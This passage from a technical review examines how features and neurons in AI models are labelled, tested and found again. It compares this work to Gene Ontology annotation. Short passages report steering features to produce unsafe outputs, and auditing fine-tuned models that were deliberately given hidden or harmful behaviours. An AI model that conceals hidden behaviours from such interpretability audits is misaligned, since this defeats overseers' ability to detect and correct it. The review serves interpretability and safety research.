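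The broad label loses points here only because the text happens to mention a bus that stops. Suppose the test text had 80 words, with "don't stop" nine times and the other kind of "stop" once. The broad label would then score 0.94, despite being wrong about most uses of "stop" in ordinary English. *Open source automated interpretability for sparse autoencoder features* uses this feature to explain why simulation scores favour labels that are too broad. The problem has been known since the method began. Bills and colleagues credit their teammate Leo Gao with discovering a "don't stop" neuron and first noticing that the labels were overly broad. In an alternative called detection, which takes less compute, a language model judges only whether a whole passage would activate the unit. The test can include passages that should not activate it, which penalises broad labels.

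Most of the original scores were low. According to Feldhus and Kopf, only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons scored 0.8 or more. An independent audit, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), tested whether neurons fired on all the text that fitted their labels and on no other text. Even among the 0.6% of neurons that GPT-4 itself rated as best explained, the labels were far from accurate. The audit also intervened on the neurons to see whether they carried the labelled concept through to the model's output, and found little or no causal effect.

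Some of these failures may be due to the neurons, since a neuron that fires for several unrelated things has no good short label. SAE features were supposed to fix that. But a low score can result from a unit that responds to unrelated things, a poor labeller or a poor simulator, and a high score can reflect the simulator's skill at guessing. The score is also not independent evidence if the same kind of model wrote and scored the label.

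### Safe-SAIL

*Safe-SAIL* (Weng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent attempt to label features for safety. It labels 1,758 features in five layers of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, in four domains: pornography, politics, violence and terror. It combines the two kinds of labelling, as it uses a fixed list of more than 70 risk categories to choose which features to label and then has a language model write free-form labels for them.

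Each layer's SAE has 20,480 features, far too many to label at reasonable cost, so Weng and colleagues filtered them with pairs of queries. One query in each pair contains a risky concept. A language model wrote the other by removing that concept and changing as little else as possible. For example, one query is about a shooting game in which "terrorist organizations" have taken over a military camp, and the model changed that phrase to "enemy forces". The full set has 10,000 pairs.

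A feature passes the filter if it meets two conditions for some category:

- **Precision above 0.75.** Of all the queries that activate the feature, more than three quarters contain the concept.
- **Recall above 0.2.** The feature fires on more than a fifth of the queries that contain the concept.

Suppose there are 100 pairs about extremism. A feature that fires on 30 of the extremist queries and 6 of the rewritten ones has a precision of 30/36, or 0.83, and a recall of 0.30, so it passes. A feature for military language in general might fire on 60 of the extremist queries and 55 of the rewritten ones. Its recall is higher, at 0.60, but its precision is only 0.52, so it fails. Weng and colleagues set the recall threshold low because a feature usually represents only part of a category, such as one kind of insult.

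This is a better way to choose features than looking at their strongest examples, because the rewritten queries rule out many features that track only the topic or the style. But the pairs are only as good as the rewriting. In another published example, the original query describes a knife attack at a foot spa in which police shot the attacker dead. The rewritten query describes a "physical altercation" in which police injured him, so some violence remains.

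The number of features that pass also depends heavily on how the researchers set up the SAE. In layer 17, they varied how many features the SAE could use at once:

| Features in use at once | Safety features found | Average simulation score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 366 | 0.37 |
| 200 | 1,160 | 0.29 |
| 500 | 775 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 264 | 0.38 |
| 2,000 | 0 | n/a |

Weng and colleagues chose 200 because it gave the most features and the finest distinctions, although it had the lowest average score. The number of "violence features" counted in a model therefore depends as much on the SAE as on the model.

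A language model wrote the labels from examples of each level of a feature's activation, weak as well as strong. The examples came from 200,000 queries, a quarter of them risky and most of the rest ordinary text. To save money on scoring, the researchers split each test query into eight segments and had the simulator predict only whether each segment would activate the feature. The resulting scores correlated at 0.8 with scores for individual tokens and cost 55% less.

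They also compared three labelling models on the same features:

| Labelling model | Average score | Share of labels above 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 0.19 | 43% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.29 | 72% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.33 | 80% |

Weng and colleagues treat a label as meaningful to humans if it scores above 0.2. That threshold is generous, since even at 0.33 the predictions account for only about 11% of the variation in a feature's activations. The differences between the rows matter more for a library, because the features were the same in each case. By the 0.2 standard, more than half of the features would be uninterpretable with one labeller and only a fifth with another. All three models date from early 2025, and current ones may well do better. That would be a reason to store the name of the labelling model with every label, as the Gene Ontology stores the source of each annotation.

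The labels are long. One has well over 100 words and covers numerical slang on Chinese adult websites, web address patterns, video quality tags and fragments of computer code. It may be accurate, but no single term in a shared vocabulary would cover everything it describes.

Some labels held up well in further tests. The researchers asked the model about 20 real adult websites, 20 invented ones with similar addresses and 20 ordinary ones. One feature labelled as detecting adult content fired for most of the real adult sites and hardly at all for the others, so it does not merely react to how an address looks. But it barely fired for OnlyFans, which the model confidently identified as an adult site, so the model must have recognised it in some other way.

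Finally, Weng and colleagues tried steering, which means strengthening or weakening a feature while the model runs and observing its output. They report results for two features. Strengthening one related to pornography raised the share of unsafe responses from 22% to 74%, but it also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a four-option general knowledge test, from 50% to 28%, barely better than guessing. Strengthening one for profanity raised the share of unsafe responses to abusive English queries from 0% to 98%. The researchers say that two such studies do not validate the whole set, which also has no features for deception.

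### Testing features against human annotations

Safe-SAIL used its paired queries to select features, so the same pairs could not serve as an independent test. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* separates selection from testing, though only for vision models. It first matches SAE features to concepts that people have marked in photographs, such as a bird's striped belly. Then it tests the matches on new pairs of pictures that differ in only one respect.

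Matching allows up to three features per concept, because an SAE may split "striped belly" into one feature for stripes and another for bellies. The procedure picks the best feature, sets aside the pictures it accounts for, and looks for another feature to cover the rest. These groups matched the annotations better than single features did, but not nearly as well as a classifier trained directly on the model's activations, so some of what the model represents about a concept does not show up in individual features.

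To make the paired pictures, the researchers used an image generator to change one attribute of a bird, such as turning a plain breast spotted, or to remove every instance of one kind of object, such as umbrellas, from a photograph of an everyday scene. They then checked the results. If the matches are right, the features for "spotted" should switch on and those for "plain" should switch off. The test score is the net change for "spotted" minus the net change for "plain". Suppose the "spotted" features switch on in 60 of 100 pairs and off in 5, a net change of +0.55, and the "plain" features switch off in 40 and on in 10, a net change of −0.30. The score is then 0.85, out of a possible 2.

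Good matches did not guarantee a good test score. With one common type of SAE, matches to the bird annotations kept improving as the dictionary grew to 2,048 entries, but the response to edited pictures peaked early and then fell sharply. On the everyday scenes, the two measures were almost unrelated across SAEs. This is probably because a larger dictionary offers more chances to find a feature that only occurs alongside the concept, such as a rain feature that matches the label "umbrella". Untrained SAEs also matched better as they grew, which supports this explanation. The researchers recommend dictionaries of moderate size.

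They also tested whether existing interpretability measures could distinguish a trained SAE from one with random weights. One measure gave the untrained SAE a higher score than the trained ones. Any score that a library relies on should first pass this test.

### Features that share a label

A label can fit a feature's examples without distinguishing that feature from its neighbours. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) examined this problem in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* while trying to reproduce well-known results from Anthropic. They used the public model Llama 3.1 8B, public SAEs with about 32,000 features per layer, and labels written by OpenAI's o4-mini.

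The researchers reproduced the basic results. A feature in layer 18 labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" fired on passages about coffee in English, German and Japanese. When they strengthened it, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita.

Other features did not match their labels. One in layer 29, labelled "references to coffee", fired on the letters "coff", including in "coffin". When the researchers weakened it and gave the model a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". A feature labelled as exposure to hazards also fired on exposure in photography. Another, labelled as climate change, fired on more than 96% of tokens.

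Layer 18 alone had five features whose labels mentioned coffee or cafés. Ronge and colleagues wrote ten words or phrases to suit each label, such as "WiFi" and "Urban roast bar" for the café culture label, and measured how strongly all five features responded. If the labels marked real differences, each list should have most strongly activated the feature it was written for. Only two of the five lists did. The feature labelled "drinks, particularly wine and coffee" fired on "cup of poison" but not on "coffee" alone.

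Across the whole model, more than 150 features had labels that mentioned coffee, and three had exactly the same label, "references to coffee". Those three fired on different words and had different effects when strengthened. A shared vocabulary would not by itself distinguish them, because all three would get the term "coffee", yet the record would look more orderly than the free-text labels did.

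Steering was also unpredictable. When asked for a favourite sport, the model switched from baseball to soccer when a tennis feature was strengthened slightly, and named tennis only when the feature was strengthened further. Steering with a feature about coffee and health produced coffee at a strength of 5 and tea at 6, and the grammar began to break down at 8. A feature about pigeons made the model name the American robin as an example of a bird.

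Ronge and colleagues picked these examples by hand, so nobody can estimate from them how many labels are wrong. They argue that a few easily found failures rule out relying on the labels where safety is at stake. That argument seems right for any single label, but it is weaker against a library that records how each label was tested. They propose focusing less on what features represent and more on whether changing them has predictable effects on the output.

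### What each kind of evidence shows

These studies support claims of very different strength, although the resulting labels can look identical. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, draw on neuroscience to separate the claims. They intend their principles as questions to revisit, not as a fixed sequence, but three of them make a useful ranking for labels:

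| Claim | Evidence it needs | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The unit responds to the concept | The unit fires when the concept is present and not otherwise | Whether the rest of the model uses this |
| The model uses the information | Removing or changing the information alters later computation or behaviour | What the unit contributes |
| The unit plays a stated role | An experiment on which rival accounts of the role disagree | How the unit works with other parts |

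Nearly all the labels described above rest on evidence that the unit responds to something. Every simulation score, however high, is evidence of this kind. So are the edited bird pictures, which show that changing the picture changes the features, but not that the model uses them. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which language models encoded grammatical properties that their task did not require. Neuroscientists have likewise found that many parts of the human visual system carry information about what kind of object someone is looking at, but only some of that information predicts how the person will classify the object.

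Steering a unit or switching it off (ablation) can show that the model's behaviour depends on it. In an example from closed labelling, Massidda and Bacciu switched off 27 units that they had matched to clothing concepts. The network became worse at recognising clothing shops, gift shops and dressing rooms, while most other scenes were little affected. In Safe-SAIL, two of the 1,758 features have evidence of this kind, from published steering results.

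Disabling a part of a system can have a clear effect even if that part is not essential. A zebra finch stops singing properly when it suddenly and briefly loses the use of a certain brain region, but it recovers when the damage is permanent, so the region cannot be essential to song. The sudden loss disrupted other regions that depend on it. The opposite problem can occur in language models, where later parts sometimes compensate after researchers switch off an earlier one, so a unit that matters may appear not to.

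To establish a unit's role, a researcher has to say what it is supposed to compute and test this against an alternative. OpenAI gave an example when it described the limits of its own labelling method. A neuron that fires on full stops might make the model begin the next word with a capital letter, or it might be counting sentences. The label "full stops" fits both roles, and even a perfect simulation score would not distinguish them. Switching the neuron off might change the output in either case. Activating it in the middle of a sentence would be more useful. If the neuron controls capital letters, the next word should become more likely to start with one. If it counts sentences, the effect should appear later, for example when the model has been asked to stop after three sentences.

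## Whether models have stable units and a hierarchy to label

A label is only worth storing if other people can find the unit again, however carefully someone tested the label. Biologists seldom have trouble finding genes again. Two laboratories that count the protein-coding genes in the human genome get nearly the same number, and a gene is still there when someone sequences the genome again with a different machine. Offspring inherit genes, and biologists can often match a gene to one in another species that descends from the same ancestor. A gene's annotation can therefore stay useful for decades, even if editors retire its term and curators have to assign a new one.

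For a concept library to work as well, people would need to be able to count model units, find them again, follow them from a model to its fine-tuned descendants, and match them between unrelated models. No kind of unit clearly allows all four. Most of the recent labelling projects use SAE features, which are already difficult to count and find again.

### Features change with the size of the dictionary

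The number of features depends on how large a dictionary the researcher chose. This would matter little if larger dictionaries eventually settled on one list of features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) tests whether this happens. The paper defines a set of units as canonical if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit is a mixture of others).

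One test of completeness used eight SAEs for the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features, and added features from larger SAEs to smaller ones. If the smaller SAE reproduces the activations better with the new feature, the feature has added missing information, and if it does worse, the feature duplicates information already there. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of these fired on the phrase "make sure". The smallest SAE was unusually inaccurate on text containing that phrase, so it had missed the phrase altogether and had not simply represented it with a broader feature.

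Larger dictionaries fill such gaps, but they also combine separate concepts into single features. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six features, one for each colour and each shape, and use two for a blue square. An SAE with room for nine can learn one feature for every combination and use only one at a time. Training rewards SAEs for using few features at a time, so it favours the nine combined features over the six simpler ones.

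Leask and colleagues looked for real mixtures by training a second SAE on the feature directions of a first one. The second SAE approximated each of 49,152 features as a sum of about four entries from a list of 2,304. A feature for Albert Einstein was split into entries for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the labels of a feature's entries, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. However, the sums accounted for only 55% of the variation in the feature directions.

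A shared vocabulary could still work if features are mixtures, since genes are not atomic either and the Gene Ontology gives one gene several terms. The lack of a fixed number of features is a more serious problem, because enrichment analysis depends on counting them. Suppose 200 of an SAE's 20,000 features (1%) carry the term "deception". If someone trains an SAE with 40,000 features on the same model and each deception feature splits into three, 600 of 40,000 (1.5%) will carry the term, although the model has not changed. The enrichment test also treats the three parts of a split feature as separate pieces of evidence, even though they may tend to change together when a company retrains the model.

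Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose the dictionary size that suits their task. They are unsure whether canonical units exist. They studied only two language models and no very large SAEs, but nothing in their results suggests that a larger dictionary would solve the problem.

### Features change with the starting point

Two SAEs of the same size can also differ. Training starts from random numbers set by a seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the seed. They then paired up the features of two SAEs and counted a pair as shared if the cosine of the angle between the two features' directions was at least 0.7. The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, so this threshold allows an angle of up to about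 45 degrees.

Even with this fairly generous threshold, two SAEs with 32,768 features each, trained on the small model Pythia 160M, shared only 42% of their features. For SAEs with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs for the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in any one had no match in the other eight.

Many unmatched features had poor labels, but some had very good ones. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1 in a detection test. The feature paired with it in the other SAE pointed in a nearly unrelated direction and fired on single characters inside longer words. A library could therefore contain a well-tested annotation for a feature that disappears when someone retrains the SAE. Keeping one published SAE would preserve the feature, but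 the library would then be tied to that SAE even as better ones appeared.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and a different seed, to measure how often each feature reappears. They estimated a feature's probability of reappearing as the share of the other 95 SAEs that contain a feature with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. The average was about 0.75, but most features had probabilities near 0 or 1, so they called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

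The shares depended on the type of SAE:

| SAE type | Features active at once | Variation reproduced | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on total strength | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Keeps only the strongest 64 (TopK) | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| Keeps only the strongest 80 (TopK) | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| Learned threshold for each feature (JumpReLU) | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

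The oldest type, which penalizes total strength, is the most stable but the least accurate. The designs in the last two rows are equally accurate, but JumpReLU has a third as many unstable features as the other. Longer training reduces instability only up to a point. In the design that keeps the 64 strongest features, about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

The unstable features fired on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and removing four times as many of them did much less damage to the model's predictions. Their labels mentioned substrings (fragments of words) 39% of the time, against 11% for stable features. A library that accepted only stable features would mostly lose features for spelling and punctuation. It might still lose something important, since a rare feature can have a large effect when it fires even if its average effect is small.

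Checking stability also reveals errors that label scores miss. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing. Automatic labels for the features could still score highly, but hardly any of the features reappeared with a new seed. The researchers also built new SAEs by pooling features from several runs and keeping those most likely to reappear, which required only a modest number of runs rather than 96. After brief further training, these SAEs reproduced the activations about as well as ordinary ones.

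### Stable subspaces

Features that change from one SAE to another can still reflect real structure in the model. Suppose a model represents related properties in a plane. One SAE covers the plane with three features pointing at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another uses features at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Every feature in the first SAE is 60 degrees from its nearest neighbour in the second, a cosine of 0.5, so none of them match. Yet both SAEs have found the same plane and can reproduce every point in it exactly.

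Gerasimov and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2. The subspace that contained one SAE's unstable features also closely approximated the subspace in the others. They reproduced the effect with artificial data built from 100 known features in a space of 32 dimensions, where 80 features pointed in general directions and 20 lay in one plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost every time, but they recovered the 20 as individual features only about a quarter of the time.

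This suggests attaching a term to a subspace where no single direction is stable. That would work for a small plane like the one in the example, but the subspace of unstable features in GPT-2 is far too big for a single term. Its effective size is about 60% of the available dimensions. That would be over 450 of the 768 dimensions in the smallest GPT-2, and presumably a great many concepts. Someone would first have to divide the subspace into smaller stable pieces, which Gerasimov and colleagues leave for future work.

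### Features shared between models

A universal SAE is a single dictionary trained on several models at once, so each entry has a counterpart in every model by design. Ognev and colleagues trained one on four small language models, and a single label often served all four. This is the best evidence so far that features can be matched across models with no common ancestor. Similarly, the wings of birds and insects do the same job but evolved separately.

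A universal SAE's features are still not canonical, because they depend on a chosen dictionary size and a random starting point, and a second universal SAE might divide the same activations differently. A universal SAE also favours what the models have in common. For example, the odd objectives that Wu and Che planted turned up in what their shared dictionary had failed to reproduce. A universal dictionary might therefore be a good source of ordinary terms but often miss what is peculiar to one model.

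### The case for individual neurons

Neurons avoid some of these difficulties because a model's design fixes their number, and finding them doesn't require training a second network. Researchers had largely given up on labelling neurons because so many seemed to respond to unrelated things. In autumn 2026, several groups argued that giving up had been a mistake.

In October, Cammarata reported preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and had helped establish the older view. The audits counted a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, the automatic labelling project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable,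 even by its most generous measure.

Cammarata gives two reasons for the change. Some early networks had design faults that made their later layers messy, and researchers had thought some neurons were jumbled because they didn't see how those neurons had developed. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but someone who saw only the end result might call the neuron a random mixture.

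The most famous example of a mixed neuron, in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape common to both, according to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review. If so, whether the neuron looks mixed depends on the vocabulary used to label it. Curators who had the terms "cat" and "car" but no term for the shape would wrongly annotate the neuron with both terms.

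The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata says it changes with how many weak activations the auditor includes. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. "One main job" is also a looser standard than "one term". The "do it yourself" neuron has a single history, but it is hard to think of a term for all three things it detects.

Other work supports parts of the argument:

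- Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as SAE features do.
- Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's companion paper, report that most neurons fire for one kind of reason, and that short descriptions can predict when they will fire. One exception was a neuron for Colorado that occasionally fired for tornadoes.
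- Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output. They did this work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic.

Each neuron that Shone and Dunlap studied adds one fixed direction to the model's activations, at a strength that depends on the input. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of the sampled cases or fewer, and that its contribution kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, one neuron fires for two unrelated inputs, a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and the fourth Gospel, whose author is John. In both cases, the neuron makes the word "John" more likely, but an automatic description of when it fires does not mention John.

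A library would need to record such a neuron's input and output separately, much as the Gene Ontology separates what a protein does from the process it contributes to. The 1% figure covers only what a neuron contributes on a single occasion, and the same neuron might contribute something else on another.

The strongest reply so far concerns how many neurons a person would have to read, even if neurons are readable. Tigges and colleagues had kept only the strongest 7.8% of the selectable neurons in one model and found that its prediction loss rose by just 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons were needed to stay within the same rise in 23 models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. In the Gemma 3 family, the smallest model needed 37.9% of its neurons for each token and the largest needed 21.5%, but the largest has so many more neurons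 that it needed about twenty times as many. A library can store millions of labels, so the number of neurons is less of a problem for building one than for using it to explain a particular answer.

Others doubt that the new view changes much. Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, *Media Monitor* reports, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a top model's workings. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) thinks that some of Goodfire's work probably carries over to the leading laboratories' own models, but that outsiders cannot check because the designs are not public. Most of this evidence is also only weeks old. Still, several groups using different methods have now found that neurons are much easier to label than people believed in 2023,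 so leaving them out of a library would be a mistake.

### Inheritance and matching

Neurons have another advantage when a company fine-tunes a model, because the new version normally has the same neurons in the same places and each can be compared directly with its counterpart in the original. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, made this comparison for models that researchers had deliberately given hidden or harmful behaviours. They found that fine-tuning reused functions the neurons already had, and that comparing the two versions helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour. A neuron kept through fine-tuning is the closest thing in AI models to a gene passed from parent to offspring. As with a gene, its function can change, so an annotation carried over from the original model would need an evidence code that marks it as inherited.

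A model trained from scratch can't inherit labels from another model, because neuron 2,760 in one does not correspond to neuron 2,760 in the other. Even neurons matched by function may not match one to one. Cammarata trained versions of an image model that differed in size by a factor of 300 and found that smaller versions had coarser neurons. Where a small network has one neuron for cars, a large one has several for particular kinds of car. An ontology suits this case well because its "is a subtype of" links would connect the large network's labels for kinds of car to the small network's label "car".

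### Which units could carry terms

The evidence so far compares as follows:

| | Neurons | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | Yes, set by the model's design | No, depends on the dictionary |
| Found again by another team | Yes | If the teams share an SAE; otherwise about half reliably, in the main GPT-2 test |
| Survives fine-tuning | The neuron does, and its function often seems to | Needs a test with the old SAE |
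| Match in an unrelated model | Needs a test for each neuron | Built into a universal SAE |

Permanent labels are better attached to neurons than to SAE features. SAE features are still useful, particularly for concepts spread over many neurons, but each annotation should include the exact SAE and how often the feature reappears when the SAE is retrained with other seeds. Labels could be attached to small subspaces when features are stable only as a group.

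One term will often need several units. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) treat a concept as a set of examples and a feature as the set of inputs on which it fires. In their illustration, three features fire on tigers, and one of them also fires on cars. "Tiger" therefore maps to all three features, but the feature that also fires on cars maps back to "tiger or car". Requiring all three features to fire can exclude the cars.

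In a standard SAE, each feature fires on one side of a flat boundary, so the region where several features fire together has no holes or dents. If a concept's examples surround examples of something else, no set of features firing together can separate the two, however large the dictionary.

Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, suggest a way to choose among dictionaries that reproduce the activations equally well. They train directions on images that people have labelled with concepts, and check whether an SAE can rebuild each direction by adding up a few of its features. They call the human concepts partial anchors, because an SAE should recover them but may also contain much else. A library could use the same idea to keep using a term when the dictionary changes. The direction trained on labelled examples would stay the same,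 and curators would record which features rebuild it in each new SAE. This only works for concepts that people have collected examples of.

### Hierarchy in the activations

An ontology also has general terms above the specific ones. If a model represented each breed of dog but nothing that all dogs share, "dog" would be a convenient heading for the breed labels but would not describe anything in the model.

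Kiho Park and co-workers found that language models do represent general categories, and in an orderly way. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, summarise the result as a sum:

corgi = dog + (corgi, given that it is a dog)

For example, suppose "dog" is (4, 0, 0), the part specific to corgis is (0, 3, 0) and the part specific to greyhounds is (0, 0, 3). A corgi is then (4, 3, 0) and a greyhound is (4, 0, 3). The first number is 4 for both, so the model cannot represent either breed in this way without also representing "dog". The breed-specific parts lie in a separate, small subspace, where the breeds form the corners of a shape.

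In such a model, the activations themselves follow the Gene Ontology's upward rule, so researchers can measure whether a parent feature fires whenever its child does.

### How absorption breaks the upward rule

An SAE can lose this structure even if the model has it. For example, it can rebuild the corgi at (4, 3, 0) from a "dog" feature at strength 4 and a "corgi, given dog" feature at strength 3, for a total strength of 7. Or it can learn a single corgi feature in the direction (0.8, 0.6, 0) and use it at strength 5. Both reconstructions are exact, but training tends to favour the second because it has a lower total strength and uses one feature instead of two. The corgi feature then also represents the dog part, so the dog feature doesn't fire, which is called absorption. Paulo and Belrose mention an example from earlier work by David Chanin and co-workers, in which a feature for words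 that start with L can fail to fire on "lion" because "lion" has its own feature.

Suppose an auditor watches a feature labelled "fraud". The same SAE has a more specific feature for insurance fraud, which fires on 100 of the test inputs. The fraud feature is silent on 30 of those 100. The usual measure is the share of the child's inputs on which the parent also fires:

P(parent active | child active) = 70/100 = 0.70

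A perfect score would be 1. An auditor who watches only the parent misses 30 cases of insurance fraud, and the label "fraud" doesn't indicate that they are missing. The misses are systematic because they are all one kind of fraud, not a random 30% of all fraud.

A shared library could partly solve this problem. If somebody has labelled the child "insurance fraud", software can find it by searching for "fraud" and all its subtypes, and the auditor can watch both features, which would catch all 100 cases. This doesn't work if nobody has labelled the child, and neither the parent's label nor the parent's strongest examples would reveal that a child is missing.

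Absorption can also be partial. Suppose both features fire on four inputs, with these strengths:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance fraud (child) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Fraud (parent) | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

The parent fires every time, so the share is 1. But the parent gets weaker as the evidence for insurance fraud gets stronger. If the auditor had set an alarm for fraud strengths above 4, it would miss inputs 3 and 4, the two clearest cases. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, call this soft absorption, as opposed to hard absorption, in which the parent does not fire.

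### How much hierarchy SAEs learn

Grandien and colleagues set out what a hierarchy of features should satisfy, using tennis as their example:

| Requirement | Example |
|---|---|
| A person can understand each feature | One feature clearly means tennis |
| Children are more specific than their parent | "Tennis racket" is narrower than "tennis" |
| Children of one parent resemble each other | Rackets and serves both concern tennis |
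| If a child fires, its parent fires | A racket feature never fires without the tennis feature |
| The parent is usually at least as strong as the child | Evidence for a tennis serve is also evidence for tennis |
| If a parent fires, one of its children often does too | A picture of tennis usually shows something more specific |
| Parent and child get stronger together | Clearer rackets mean a stronger tennis feature |

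The fourth requirement rules out hard absorption, and the fifth and seventh detect soft absorption. These last two should hold on average but not for every picture, since a model may be more confident that a picture shows an egg than that the egg came from a chicken.

They tested six types of SAE on activations from three models that process images, using only visual data. Most SAEs do not come with a hierarchy, so the researchers built one from 500,000 images by linking a specific feature to a more general one that usually fired with it. They then scored the links on another 500,000 images. This procedure excluded pairs with severe hard absorption, so the scores make the SAEs look better in that respect than they are.

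With the image model CLIP, five of the six types produced a hierarchy:

| SAE type | Features in the hierarchy | Features at the third level or deeper |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (TopK) | 2,120 | 80 |
| Grouped features (EWG-SAE) | 974 | 3 |
| Nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 2 |
| Nested sparsity | 3,341 | 1,147 |
| Built-in hierarchy (H-SAE) | 6,137 | 0 |

The sixth type picks features one at a time, each to cover what the earlier ones missed. It discourages similar features from firing together and produced no hierarchy. Even the standard SAE, which wasn't designed to find a hierarchy, placed about a third of its features in sensible groups, but its parent and child features rarely fired together in the right proportions.

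The two nested types are called Matryoshka SAEs. With nested dictionaries, a small part of the dictionary must reproduce the activations on its own, as must successively larger parts. With nested sparsity, the SAE must reproduce the activations well using only its few strongest features, and again using more. Both types reduced hard absorption, but soft absorption remained. Nested sparsity gave the best overall result and the only hierarchy with many features below the second level. In that hierarchy, second-level features were clearly more specific than first-level ones, but specificity changed little below the second level.

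The totals were similar when the researchers repeated the training with three seeds. This shows that an SAE of a given type reliably produces about the same amount of hierarchy, but not that the same features end up in the same places.

Muchane and colleagues designed an SAE with a built-in hierarchy to fit Park's geometry. Each general feature has its own small SAE, which runs only when that feature is active. The child features in the small SAE therefore cannot fire without their parent, so hard absorption between them is impossible. They trained the hierarchical SAE on activations from the language model Gemma 2 2B, using Wikipedia text in several languages. It reproduced the activations better than a standard SAE, and in one published example a general feature for marriage had children for weddings, engagement and divorce.

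The same design did badly in the visual tests. Its children were often more general than their parents or had no clear meaning, and the strengths of parents and children were poorly correlated. The language results may be better because Park's geometry comes from language models. The tests also differed. Muchane and colleagues relied partly on reading examples, while Grandien and colleagues automatically measured how similar a feature's images are to each other. Until someone runs a similar automatic test on text, the built-in hierarchy shows only that an SAE can obey the upward rule, not that the resulting links are true.

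Links that do come from the data can also be wrong. In one hierarchy, CLIP's bird features included angels, presumably because of the wings. In another, a general "pool" feature had children for swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. CLIP learned from images paired with captions, and captions use "pool" for both the water and the game. The feature fires on all these pictures, but it matches an English word rather than a concept. If a library included the link between "pool" and billiards, every billiards feature would inherit any terms above "pool", such as "body of water".

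So far, the evidence supports linking a general feature to its more specific children, with people checking each link, but it supports little below that level. Biologists can use many levels because they know how the things they classify are related. A library could also have many levels of terms, but the lower ones would come from human knowledge of the subject, and nobody has shown that a model's features match them. Grandien and colleagues suggest fixing only the top of the hierarchy in advance and letting training find the rest.

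## Why a few units get most of the labels

Even if a model has stable units in a sensible hierarchy, researchers still have to choose which ones to study. Biologists faced the same choice with human genes, and they have studied some for decades and hardly studied others. The Gene Ontology's annotations therefore reflect how much attention each gene has received as well as what it does.

### How well-known genes stay well known

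Many experiments now measure thousands of genes at once and find several hundred that behave differently in, for example, a tumour. No laboratory can follow up all of them, so researchers run an enrichment analysis, pick a term that stands out and study genes that carry it. Curators then add the results to the ontology. Genes without annotations drop out early because the software cannot connect them to any term. *Gene annotation bias impedes biomedical research* (Haynes, Tomczak and Khatri, 2018) calls this a self-perpetuating cycle.

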